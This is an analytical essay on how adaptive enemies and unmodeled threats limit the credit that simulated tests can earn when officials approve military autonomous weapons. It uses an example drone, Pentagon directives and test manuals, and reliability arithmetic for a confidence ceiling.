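# Adaptive Enemies and Unmodeled Threats as a Limit on Simulation Evidence for Military Autonomy

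## What simulation credit is and why an adapting enemy may limit it

Armed forces are buying machines that carry out part of a mission without a person steering them, such as drones that navigate alone and missiles that search for their own targets. Before troops receive one, officials have to judge whether it works well enough. Some of their evidence comes from trials with real equipment, and much of the rest comes from simulation, in which a computer models the terrain, the weather, the machine's sensors and the enemy. Simulation is cheap and repeatable, but the simulated enemy can do only what programmers made possible, while a real enemy watches the machine at work and looks for a way to beat it. This weakness matters more in war than in most other uses of simulation, and the dispute is over how much to trust simulated results because of it.

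### Simulated tests, live tests and credit

The running example is a small armed drone. An operator picks a target, and the drone has to find its own way to the target area while the enemy jams its signals. The drone carries a satellite navigation receiver, sensors that track its movement, and a downward-facing camera whose pictures it compares with stored images of the ground.

In a test simulation, a program tracks the drone's position, computes what each sensor would register there, and feeds those readings to the drone's navigation software. The software returns steering commands, the program moves the drone accordingly, and the cycle repeats many times a second until the drone arrives, crashes or gets lost. The program then starts another flight with different wind or a jammer on a different hill, and it can complete thousands of flights overnight.

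The enemy in such a program comes from a threat model, the description of enemy equipment, behavior and tactics that a simulation or test uses. For the drone, it might list two types of jammer, their power, where the enemy tends to put them and when their crews switch them on. Jamming is a countermeasure, meaning anything an enemy does to make a system fail. Decoys and concealment are others. Jamming is also part of electronic warfare, which means using the radio spectrum to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's systems, and defending against such use. Jamming drowns out a signal, so the receiver shows no position. Spoofing replaces the signal with a false one, so the receiver shows a position that looks normal but is wrong.

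A live test is a trial with real equipment in a physical environment. For example, the drone being tested flies over a range while a ground crew turns on a jammer. The jammer is often a threat surrogate, meaning a stand-in for enemy equipment, because testers seldom own the enemy's latest model. In some live tests, a script fixes what the enemy side does and when. Others allow free play, in which the people playing the enemy choose their own tactics.

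Simulation credit is the weight that officials give to simulated results, in place of live results, when they decide whether a system may enter service. Suppose the drone's test plan calls for fifty live flights, and the program office proposes to fly ten and simulate the rest. Officials who accept that plan give the simulation a lot of credit. They normally do so only after validation, a check of how well the simulation matches the real world for a stated use, and accreditation, the official decision that it is acceptable for that use (the Pentagon has separate rules for both). Both apply only to the stated use, so a simulation that passed its checks for jamming gets no credit for spoofing.

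Programs want this credit because live flights are hard to arrange and can be dangerous. Each flight needs a range, a crew and clear airspace, and sometimes the drone is lost. Strong jamming can disrupt civil aircraft and phone networks well outside the range, so authorities restrict it, and an armed drone that loses its way endangers people nearby. Live flights are also unlikely to reveal rare failures. If the navigation software fails once in 2,000 flights, fifty live flights have only about a 2.5 percent chance of showing the fault. A hundred thousand simulated flights would show it around fifty times, provided that the simulation reproduces the fault.

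### The objection

An adaptive adversary is an enemy that observes a system and changes its own methods to defeat it. The objection to simulation credit starts from there:

1. A simulation contains only threats that its builders anticipated and put in.
2. An adaptive adversary chooses its actions after seeing the system, and prefers actions that the system handles badly.
3. More runs of the same simulation give no evidence about threats that are absent from it.
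4. Therefore the confidence that simulated results can justify has a ceiling, and so does the credit they deserve, however many runs the testers make.

The premise about anticipated threats is nearly a truism, but it is easy to overstate. Builders have to anticipate the physics and rules of a simulation, but not every enemy move that those allow. If they model how radio waves travel and let the jammers move freely, the program can produce thousands of enemy moves that nobody wrote down, and some may surprise the builders. It cannot produce an action outside its physics and rules. For example, a program that doesn't model smoke will never show an enemy laying smoke under the drone's camera.

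The argument depends most on its premise about the enemy's choice. Every simulation leaves things out, and engineers in other fields accept this. A bridge model may omit certain wind patterns, but those winds do not become more common because the bridge is weak against them, so old weather records still give a fair idea of how often they will occur. That reasoning fails in war because the enemy can adapt. Once it recovers a crashed drone and learns how heavily the drone depends on its camera, attacks on the camera that the simulation omitted can go from rare to routine. Good performance can even hasten this, since a drone that withstands jamming gives the enemy a reason to try something else.

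An enemy cannot always adapt, because adapting takes time, resources and some chance to observe the system. An enemy that never recovers a drone, or faces one only in the first hours of a war, may keep using its old jammers.

Suppose the drone reaches its target area in 97 percent of 10,000 simulated flights. The statistical margin on that figure is about a third of a percentage point either way, and a million flights would shrink it to about a thirtieth of a point. The testers would then know very precisely how the drone performs against the two jammers in the threat model, but they would have learned nothing about how it performs in smoke.

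### Three claims of different strength

People who raise this objection can mean quite different things by it, and the differences decide what would count as a reply.

The mildest version, the no-evidence claim, is that simulated results, taken alone, carry no evidence about unmodeled threats. An unmodeled threat is an enemy action or device missing from the threat model, whether the builders left it out, did not know of it, or could not have known of it because nobody had invented it yet. The claim is hard to dispute as long as it includes the words "taken alone." An engineer can sometimes argue that the results extend to an unmodeled threat. If the simulated drone copes with a complete loss of satellite navigation, it should cope with the same loss from a jammer nobody has seen before, because the loss affects the drone in the same way. Checking a system against the effect of an attack,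 whatever its cause, is called effect-level testing. The argument can be good, but it relies on knowledge of how the drone works as well as on the simulation runs, and it does not help with an attack whose effect is itself new.

The conclusion of the numbered argument is that no number of simulation runs can raise confidence above a fixed ceiling. This also requires a real chance that the enemy will use an unmodeled threat and that the threat will work. The premises don't determine how high the ceiling is. It could be 99 percent for a drone that flies once against a slow-moving enemy, or 40 percent for one that flies daily for a year over the same front. The ceiling is also fixed only for a given threat model. If the builders add smoke to the simulation and the drone still gets through, the ceiling rises.

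The low-weight claim is the strongest, and holds that simulation should count for little when officials decide on fielding. It also requires showing that the ceiling is low and that the time and money taken from simulation would produce better evidence elsewhere. Live testing would not necessarily do so, since fifty live flights against the same two jammers would also leave out the smoke. A person can therefore accept the no-evidence claim and the ceiling claim and still want a great deal of simulation. Proving only the no-evidence claim, which is the easy part, does not justify giving simulation little weight.

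### Four kinds of threat

How much the objection matters for a given system depends on which threats will actually defeat that system. These threats fall into four kinds, according to how they relate to the simulation.

The builders have modeled some threats well. For example, they measured the power and antenna pattern of a common jammer and found that simulated flights agreed with live ones. The objection does not apply to threats like this. Simulated results are good evidence about them, and extra runs are worth having.

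Other threats are in the simulation but modeled badly. For example, a simulated spoofer might shift the drone's apparent position by two kilometers in a single jump. The navigation software catches this because the motion sensors recorded no such movement. A skilled crew with a real spoofer might start from the true position and shift it a few meters at a time, slowly enough for the check to miss it. The simulated flights then give a high score that is wrong, which is worse than no score. Strictly speaking, this is not an unmodeled threat, since the threat model includes spoofing. The fix is better validation, for instance with recordings from real spoofers.

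A threat can also be known but left out of the simulation. The test team knows that smoke hides the ground, but may have omitted it because no one had a trustworthy model of how smoke affects the camera, because the schedule was short, or because the contractor's programmers were not cleared to read the intelligence report on an enemy smoke generator. The team can at least list such gaps. Officials who read the list can then give the simulation less credit or set operating limits, which are the conditions under which they approve a system for use. For the drone, one limit might rule out missions over ground where the enemy is known to lay smoke.

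The last category is threats that nobody on the test team has thought of, including secret devices that the enemy already owns but the team doesn't know about. Examples are imperfect, because a threat no longer belongs in this category once somebody has written it down. Such threats often look simple in hindsight. For example, an enemy who has watched a dozen flights might notice that the drones all pass over the same bend in a river, where the camera finds an easy match, and post a few soldiers there with shotguns.

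The objection applies fully to threats not yet conceived, because nobody can list them, check a model of them or write an operating limit that names them. How much this matters depends on what share of the drone's losses in war such threats would cause. If most losses would come from slow spoofing and smoke, the ceiling is mostly a matter of effort, and better simulation would raise it, but better modeling of spoofers and smoke will not help much if most would come from tricks like the one at the river bend.

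### The official standard

American policy on autonomy in weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, already requires confidence that these weapons will work against an enemy that adapts. Under the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that the weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". Under the revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the same measures "will provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

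Both changes affect simulation credit. No test can ensure success against an enemy who has yet to choose a method, so testers could not meet the standard in the 2012 wording. "Sufficient confidence" is a matter of degree, so a ceiling on confidence is a problem only if it is below the sufficient level, for which the directive gives no figure. The directive ties the standard of testing to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to hit. It does not specify how much of the confidence may come from simulation. The phrase about "realistic and practicable" countermeasures somewhat narrows what testers must prepare for, since it excludes fantastic ones. But the soldiers' method at the river bend is both realistic and practicable, and a test team can apply the phrase only to countermeasures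 it has thought of.

The softening is also incomplete, because the 2023 section on testing duties still opens with the older aim, "to ensure" that systems function against adaptive adversaries. Unlike the 2012 version, that section also requires programs to use automated tools "such as modeling and simulation" whenever feasible to check that a software change has not damaged critical safety features.

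The directive's definition of failure covers jamming, spoofing, decoys and other enemy countermeasures, along with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". A drone defeated by an unmodeled threat has therefore failed under the directive, even if the test plan did not include that threat.

The directive's requirements for the drone depend on whether it is armed and who picks the target. The policy does not cover unarmed platforms, so a scouting version would not have to meet the testing standard even if it used identical navigation software. The armed version, whose operator selects the target, counts as semi-autonomous, so it must meet the standard but does not need approval from the most senior officials. A version that chose its own targets on arrival would generally need that approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version of an approved autonomous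 weapon needs a new senior review if, for example, the expected countermeasures have changed enough to fall outside the earlier approval. If the enemy changes but the weapon does not, the weapon is covered by a separate duty to monitor the operational environment and retest where needed.

This text may change or may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advised clients that the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The memorandum does not mention adaptive adversaries, so the Pentagon can keep or drop the 2023 clause.

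It does require AI systems to be both reliable and robust. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", which simulated flights against a fixed threat model can measure. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. The objection applies to robustness because an unmodeled threat would put the drone outside those conditions.

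In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense policy bill for fiscal 2027 that would write the adaptive-adversary test into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds, would have to ensure that weapons function "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" and are robust enough to minimize failures. This wording matches the opening of the directive's testing section rather than its policy statement, which refers to sufficient confidence. If the final law kept this wording, it would restore the stricter promise of 2012, and a defense secretary could not revise it alone. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could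 eventually show how often fielded systems meet threats that their tests left out.

On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its bill, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The House passed its own version by 216 to 212, as Williams (2026) reported on 23 July in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still lobbying the leaders of both armed services committees in early October, and its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) suggests that the two chambers had not yet agreed on a common text. The testing clause will bind the Pentagon only if the final text keeps it and either the president signs the bill or Congress overrides a veto.

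## How the enemy gets into a simulation and who checks it

The drone's threat model, with its two types of jammer, begins with information that intelligence agencies collect about foreign equipment. Analysts condense this information into a threat description, and engineers turn the description into numbers and code. The test team then puts the result into a scenario and runs it. Some information is lost at every step, and the official checks catch some of these losses much better than others.

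### From intelligence report to simulated opponent

The best source of information on a foreign jammer is the jammer itself. The Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA), a joint unit of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), helps American testers obtain such equipment. In fiscal 2025, the unit drew up a list of fifty priority items of foreign equipment, according to the chapter *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* in DOT&E's annual report. The fiscal 2024 edition of the chapter included satellite navigation jammers among the equipment in demand. When testers can't get the real item, TETRA gives them intelligence data on its characteristics.

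That data can be incomplete. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) gives the unknown performance of a foreign weapon as its example of "knowledge uncertainty," which comes from a lack of information and generally has no probability distribution. Testers can draw wind speeds at random because they know roughly how often each one occurs, but they have no such frequencies for the power of a jammer that nobody has measured. Even a captured jammer reveals little about how many the enemy owns or when the crews switch them on.

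Analysts next write a threat report for the program, which the Pentagon calls a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report. The Defense Acquisition University's guidance, *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, tells planners to show how a system will perform against the threats and countermeasures in the validated threat document. If the analysts leave out smoke, the guidance gives planners no reason to add it. The reports also become outdated. In fiscal 2025, TETRA reviewed one program's report to add weaknesses that came with AI, 5G networks and cloud computing. Engineers without the right clearance may also have to work from a less detailed version.

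Building a numerical model from the report is slow. Rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, high-fidelity models, according to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, another chapter of the same annual report. Recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two threat models validated by intelligence agencies for use in operational tests. DOT&E started work in fiscal 2023 on models of enemy electronic warfare systems that use AI, and TETRA was still developing them in fiscal 2025. The drone's testers would need a model of this kind to represent a jammer that changes its signal when the drone resists.

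TETRA counts 20 radio, infrared and optical threat models for fiscal 2025, plus more than 50 detailed ones that react to what the tested system does. The fiscal 2024 report has the same counts, so it is unclear how many are new. TETRA's database sorts about 3,380 threats by type of equipment, such as missiles, torpedoes and tanks. This works for weapons but not for a trick that needs no special equipment, like the ambush at the river bend.

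Someone also has to decide what the simulated jamming crew does. TETRA's analysts study enemy tactics, and programmers can turn their findings into rules such as "switch on when a drone comes within 15 kilometers." The crew then follows these rules in every run, even if they fail every time. Where intelligence is lacking, programmers may assume the enemy would act as their own side would, for example by keeping jamming power low to protect its own army's satellite navigation. An enemy willing to lose its own navigation for an hour could jam at much higher power.

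The scenario further limits which threats the drone faces, because a jammer in the model library affects the results only if the planners place it near the drone's route. The last step is the runs for record, which produce the results officials will count. *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), the Pentagon's general rule on checking simulations, requires accreditation records to identify the version of the model. If the enemy changes its methods after accreditation, the accredited version is out of date, and updating it requires more checking.

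### A jamming model for the drone

The jamming part of the drone's simulation might have these variables:

| Variable | Example setting |
|---|---|
| Transmitter power | 10 watts |
| Frequency | Main civil satellite navigation band |
| Antenna | Equal strength in all directions |
| Number and movement | Two jammers, both stationary |
| Distance from the drone | 10 kilometers |
| Loss from terrain | None (clear line of sight) |
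| Switch-on rule | When a drone comes within 15 kilometers |
| Receiver's tolerance | Fails if jamming is 40,000 times stronger than the satellite signal |

From most of these the program computes how strong the jamming is at the drone's receiver compared with the satellite signal:

J/S = (P × G / S) × (λ / 4πd)² / L

P is the jammer's power, G the antenna gain, S the satellite signal's strength at the receiver, λ the wavelength (about 19 centimeters), d the distance and L the loss from terrain. With the settings above, the jamming arrives about 160,000 times stronger than the satellite signal, so the receiver fails. Doubling the distance divides this ratio by four, so the jammer is effective up to about 20 kilometers away.

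The weak point of the formula is L. A ridge that weakens the signal a hundredfold cuts the jammer's reach from 20 kilometers to 2. A program that ignores ridges would therefore overestimate the jammer's reach there tenfold, and one that ignores reflections from a hillside could underestimate it. Better measurements can fix these errors, because the program already has a place for the correct number.

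The table has no variable for other countermeasures, such as hanging nets across a valley, shining a laser into the drone's camera, covering landmarks with camouflage or shelling the launch crew. Some gaps arise because the program doesn't model how two of its parts affect each other. Suppose the camera module is set so that the drone recognizes the ground 98 percent of the time, wherever it is. An enemy could save its jamming until the drone crosses a large lake, where the camera has nothing to match. The simulation includes both the jammer and the lake, but its results would show nothing unusual.

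Engineers can add a variable for a countermeasure once somebody thinks of it. For example, TETRA worked with a Pentagon center for countermeasure testing to support the Army's tests of an autonomous transport vehicle. The center found that it could imitate enemy lasers aimed at the vehicle's laser-ranging sensors.

### Who vouches for the simulated enemy

The Department of Defense instruction assigns validation according to what a model represents. The DIA's director has the final say on models of foreign forces and capabilities, and each armed service has the final say on models of its own forces. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency is responsible for terrain. So in the drone's simulation, the DIA is responsible for the jammer models, and the service that buys the drone is responsible for the drone model. The service's operational test agency then decides whether to accredit the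 simulation for the operational test.

The DIA's authority covers foreign forces as well as their equipment, so it extends to how a jamming crew behaves. But the instruction does not give a method for checking behavior. Modelers are expected to refine their work with data from a "referent," a codified body of knowledge about the thing being modeled. A captured jammer and its measurements can supply a referent, but there are no data on a decision the enemy has not yet made.

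DOT&E's older guidance, *M&S for Test and Evaluation*, also required the test office to approve validation reports on threat models, which it did through TETRA. That guidance builds on memos that the Pentagon cancelled in December 2024. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop functions not required by law, so the approval of threat models could have moved elsewhere. There is no public sign that it did. DOT&E's March 2026 report still describes TETRA as leading the validation and certification of threat models and mentions no new approving authority.

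The reorganization reduced the number of people available to review test plans and simulations. The office's authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026, according to tables in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) puts the starting figure at 126. The GAO tables don't list TETRA separately, because its analysts come from the DIA, so the effect on threat modeling is unknown. Staff who oversee individual programs told GAO they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified work, and many threat reports and models are classified.

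### The rules for missing live data

The Department of Defense's detailed rules are in *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which applies to simulation results that testers use "in lieu of required live data." This use amounts to simulation credit. The manual explicitly covers threat models and allows testers to simulate threats when they can't get the real ones.

It also limits how far testers may extrapolate beyond their live flights. Suppose the test team flew the drone against jammers of 5 and 10 watts and wants simulated results for 50 watts. Testers should plan their live flights to minimize this extrapolation. Where they have no live data, they must discuss the simulated results in light of their limitations, and in some cases the lack of live data "may prevent" accreditation. They may use physical laws to extend results if they understand the model's limits and quantify the uncertainty.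 The 50-watt case might be acceptable because the formula for radio signal strength is well established, although the team would still need to know how the receiver performs under such a strong signal.

Extrapolating to smoke is different because the team would be leaving out a variable rather than extending a known one. The manual also covers this case by requiring validation plans to describe any missing parameters that could significantly influence the results. A careful plan for the drone would therefore list smoke as missing.

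The manual agrees with the objection about the value of more runs. It separates statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as testers collect more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which does not. Validation reports have to estimate both, by rough educated guesses if necessary. But the manual attributes systematic uncertainty to "unknown but constant errors," and the error caused by an adapting enemy changes over time. The simulation may be nearly right in the drone's first week at the front and badly wrong three months later, after the enemy has examined a few wrecks.

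### Why past data cannot certify future choices

Suppose the testers have recordings of 200 encounters between enemy jamming crews and an older drone that relied entirely on satellite navigation. They build a model of crew behavior from 100 of the recordings and find that it predicts the other 100 very well. This follows the manual's rule that testers may not validate a model with the data they used to build it. The rule keeps them from trusting a model that only reproduces the data it was built from.

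The crews in those recordings nearly always jammed, because jamming nearly always worked. It works less well against the new drone, which has a camera, so the crews now have a reason to try something that appears in none of the 200 recordings. In the validated model, they would keep jamming. Holding back half of the data would not fix this, and neither would adding a thousand more recordings from the same period, because all of them would describe an enemy facing the old drone.

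Old measurements remain good evidence about the jammer's physics, because radio waves will weaken with distance next year just as they do now, whatever the enemy decides. The crew's behavior is less predictable, but crews have training, habits and limited supplies, and many will keep doing what they have done before. Past data can therefore support a forecast for the first weeks of a deployment and show how quickly the enemy has changed its methods. It cannot show that the simulated crew's list of options is complete.

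### The manual for autonomous systems

A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers testing for systems that use AI or act autonomously. It focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, and would apply to a drone camera that learned landmarks this way. It does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, often in a simulator. The Pentagon intends to add both when test procedures for them mature. If the contractor trained the drone's steering by reinforcement learning, the simulation manual would still cover it, but this one would not.

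Live, virtual and constructive environments combine real equipment, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. The manual for autonomous systems requires testers to focus the accreditation of such an environment on "the fidelity of representing the DoD system performance and environmental considerations." Because that sentence doesn't mention the enemy, a test team could read it as permission to check carefully that the simulated drone flies like the real one over realistic ground, but accept the simulated jamming crew without checking it.

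The rest of the manual doesn't support that reading. The same section requires simulations to follow Instruction 5000.61 and the simulation manual, so the DIA's authority and the rules on threat models still apply. "Environmental considerations" could also include the threat environment, a phrase that appears elsewhere in the manual.

Several other clauses cover hostile action during tests, but only some require it. Tests of the AI model on its own "may include" its performance under adversarial attack. Tests of survivability and lethality "must" include techniques for defeating AI, such as evasion, which means deceiving a system into giving wrong results. A painted landmark that misleads the drone's camera would be an example of evasion. Test plans must also account for conditions, including malicious ones, that could push the system outside its expected limits.

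These clauses require testers to attack the system, but they do not establish which attacks a real enemy would choose or how testers should judge a simulated enemy's choices. For independent test data, the manual calls for pre-existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses for defense planning. The data must also include examples unlike those the AI trained on. These are useful for checking how the camera performs in unfamiliar weather or terrain, but less useful for checking how the system handles an inventive enemy, because testers still choose the examples.

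The Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks do not close this gap. The Department of Defense guidebook on simulation recommends a nine-step validation process. In the third step, testers choose the factors they expect to affect the results or that the operational evaluation requires. They can include enemy tactics, and a good team would. But if they omit a factor at this step, it can easily stay out of the later steps, which set acceptance criteria, estimate how much data the team needs, and compare simulated with live results.

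The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as suited to changing and perhaps adversarial environments. But it leaves to future editions a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning and a more detailed discussion of how to validate and accredit data and models. Official guidance is therefore least developed for a kind of AI that programs might well choose for fighting an adaptive adversary.

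The instruction and the two manuals require somebody to validate the simulated enemy, so the sentence on accreditation does not exempt it from checks. But these documents provide no test of whether the enemy's choices are realistic or its options complete.

### The reply that officials can refuse credit

Defenders of the current system can answer that the rules already account for this. Accreditation applies only to a stated use, the plan has to disclose missing parameters, and a test agency can refuse to accredit a simulation that lacks live data. The older DOT&E guidance even includes a sample sentence about an imaginary "Big Weapon Model" that "does not include threat countermeasures" and so simulates every scenario in a clear environment. Officials who read a similar sentence about the drone would know not to rely on its simulated results for a jammed area.

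This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Pentagon treats simulated results as proof, and it works well for known omissions such as smoke. But officials have to decide how much credit to refuse, and the rules don't explain how. The manual says that missing live data may prevent accreditation "in some instances," without saying which. Officials who refused credit whenever an enemy might do something unforeseen would refuse it for every weapon, while refusing it only for the gaps on the list would mean treating unlisted threats as though they did not exist.

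Refusal also depends on who reviews the simulation. DOT&E approves the simulation strategy only for programs on its oversight list, which shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that in February 2026 the list held just 15 of the roughly 110 programs on the Pentagon's faster "middle tier" route. If the drone took that route, the service's own test agency would probably decide on accreditation without DOT&E's review. That agency may well be strict, but it is part of the service that wants the drone.

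The rules may soon change, since the test office promised in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" its policy, guidance and manuals. Outsiders also now have more difficulty finding out how often officials refuse credit. By August 2026 the office had removed all public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, keeps copies of the annual reports and oversight lists.

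## The arithmetic of the ceiling

A short formula can help officials decide how much to discount a simulation's results. It separates the part of the drone's failure rate that simulated flights can measure from the part they can't, however many flights the testers run.

### The formula

Let p be the chance that a mission meets an unmodeled threat. Let m be the drone's failure rate on missions that meet only modeled threats, and u its failure rate on missions that meet an unmodeled one. The overall failure rate F is then:

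F = (1 − p)m + pu

Simulated flights provide evidence about m. The best possible result is that the drone completes all N flights, but even then the testers can't conclude that m is zero, because a rare fault may not have turned up. The rule of three puts m at no more than about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. The rule comes from the chance of completing all N flights, which is (1 − m)^N. For 10,000 flights, that chance is about 5 percent if m is 3/10,000, and lower if m is higher. Drug researchers apply the same rule to side effects that no patient in a trial experienced, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

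Suppose p is 0.1, so one mission in ten meets an unmodeled threat, and nobody knows anything about u. The testers then have to allow for the worst case, u = 1, in which every such mission fails. After 10,000 clean flights, the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.0003 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.10027. After a million, it is 0.1000027. The extra 990,000 flights lower the bound by less than three hundredths of a percentage point.

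The term pu doesn't depend on N, so more flights cannot bring the bound below 0.1. Simulation alone therefore cannot support a claim that this drone succeeds on more than 90 percent of its missions. In general, the ceiling is 1 − pu, with u set at the highest value consistent with the evidence.

Evidence about u has a much larger effect. If the testers can show that the drone fails on at most 30 percent of the missions that meet an unmodeled threat, the bound after 10,000 clean flights drops from 0.10027 to about 0.030. That drop is about 260 times as large as the one from the extra 990,000 flights. Effect-level testing or a simulated search for new threats might supply such evidence, but it will have its own uncertainty. Testers who are 95 percent confident in their limit on m and 90 percent confident in their limit on u are guaranteed only 85 percent confidence that both limits hold.

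The rule of three also assumes that simulated flights resemble real missions and occur in realistic proportions. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for self-driving cars. A car's failure rate depends on how often each driving situation occurs in service. Testers who pick the hardest situations may find more faults, but they can't calculate the failure rate from the results, even after covering every situation on their list. The paper also points out that nobody has a rigorous way to convert a simulation's fidelity into a measure of risk. If the drone's simulation understated failures against known jammers by one percentage point, the bound would rise from 0.10027 to about 0.109.

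### The older problem of too few tests

Butler and Finelli (1993) described a different limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, testers running one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

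*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for predicting future reliability from a failure-free test record. For an observer who knows nothing else about the software, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failure after T failure-free hours is T/(T + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give a 50 percent chance of a thousand more, and a 95 percent chance of only about 53 more. Any stronger claim needs good reasons from outside the test record.

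Their data from a command and control system also show diminishing returns from testing and repair. Total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Test evidence for self-driving cars is similarly scarce. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating the cars' reliability would take millions, if not billions, of test miles.

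Fast computers have eased the shortage. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that testers could now run very extensive tests in simulation. Other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test setup is trustworthy, and for the drone that setup includes the threat model.

So simulation can solve the problem of too few tests without raising the ceiling. Suppose officials will accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance per mission that the drone attacks its own side. Live flights could never demonstrate this, but three million simulated flights without such an attack could do so for modeled threats. Even if those flights had shown m to be zero, if p is 0.1, u would still have to be below one in 100,000 to meet the limit, and the simulated flights provide no evidence that it is.

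### Adding time

Butler and Finelli assumed a constant chance of failure. They noted that if the chance changed during a mission, even more testing would be required, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point. An adapting enemy creates the same difficulty over weeks and months.

A simple model treats new countermeasures as arriving at random, one every 90 days on average. The chance that at least one has arrived by day t is then:

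1 − e^(−t/90)

The chance that the threat model is outdated is then 28 percent after 30 days, 63 percent after 90 days and 86 percent after 180 days. It reaches 10 percent after nine and a half days, so officials who want to keep the risk below that level would have to update the model about every nine days.

A new countermeasure doesn't affect every mission at once, because the enemy has to manufacture it and train crews to use it. Suppose a countermeasure affects a third of missions once it has arrived. Then p is about 0.09 on day 30 and 0.29 on day 180. If nobody knows anything about u, the ceiling falls from 91 percent to 71 percent between those dates, although neither the drone nor the simulation has changed.

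The 90-day average is only an illustration, and recent wars provide better evidence of the pace. The model also simplifies by assuming that countermeasures arrive at random. An enemy that first has to recover and study a wreck may produce nothing for two months and then several countermeasures in quick succession. In that case the model overstates the risk early in the deployment and may understate it later.

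Researchers who study self-driving cars also account for changing conditions. A constant failure rate is appropriate when neither the vehicle nor the statistical properties of its operating conditions change, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Salako and Muhammad (2026) similarly restrict their reliability results in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* to periods between significant changes in the software or its surroundings, unless an assessor extends the method.

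One such extension measures how much old evidence is worth after a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, imagine a car with a clean winter record that now has to drive in summer. The assessor wants to be confident that it fails in at most one summer situation in 1,000, and has seen it handle 200 without failure. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises that confidence from 84.4 to about 89.9 percent, roughly as much as 120 summer situations would, and further winter evidence adds little.

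Old evidence therefore keeps some value, but the result depends on the assessor being 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. Weather and traffic records can support that belief. But officials have reason to expect conditions to get worse for the drone once an enemy has studied it.

### Adding choice

The arrival model covers when a new countermeasure appears, but the enemy also decides how often to use each one it has. Suppose the testers have now measured the drone's performance in smoke, and their records of past missions look like this:

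| Countermeasure | Share of past missions | Drone's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer A | 60% | 1% |
| Jammer B | 30% | 2% |
| Spoofing | 9% | 5% |
| Smoke | 1% | 60% |

The drone's average failure rate over past missions is 2.25 percent. If the enemy learns how well smoke works and uses it every time, the rate rises to 60 percent. Smoke is the enemy's best response, meaning the option that works best against the drone as it is. Wind and short supplies will sometimes prevent its use. If the enemy can lay smoke on half of all missions and otherwise behaves as before, the drone fails about 31 percent of the time. As the enemy learns and builds up its stocks, the failure rate moves from the average toward the worst case.

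Game theorists measure the damage that a best response can do by a strategy's exploitability, which is the gap between the result that the best possible strategy would guarantee and the result that the actual strategy gets against its best response. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices and plays paper. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average against everyone, and so has an exploitability of zero. A drone can have an excellent average record and still be highly exploitable, like the player who always chooses rock.

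Testers can calculate the enemy's best response only from the options in their simulation. Adding an option can make the worst case worse but never better, since the enemy can always ignore it. The real worst case can therefore be worse than the simulated one, even if testers calculate the simulated one perfectly.

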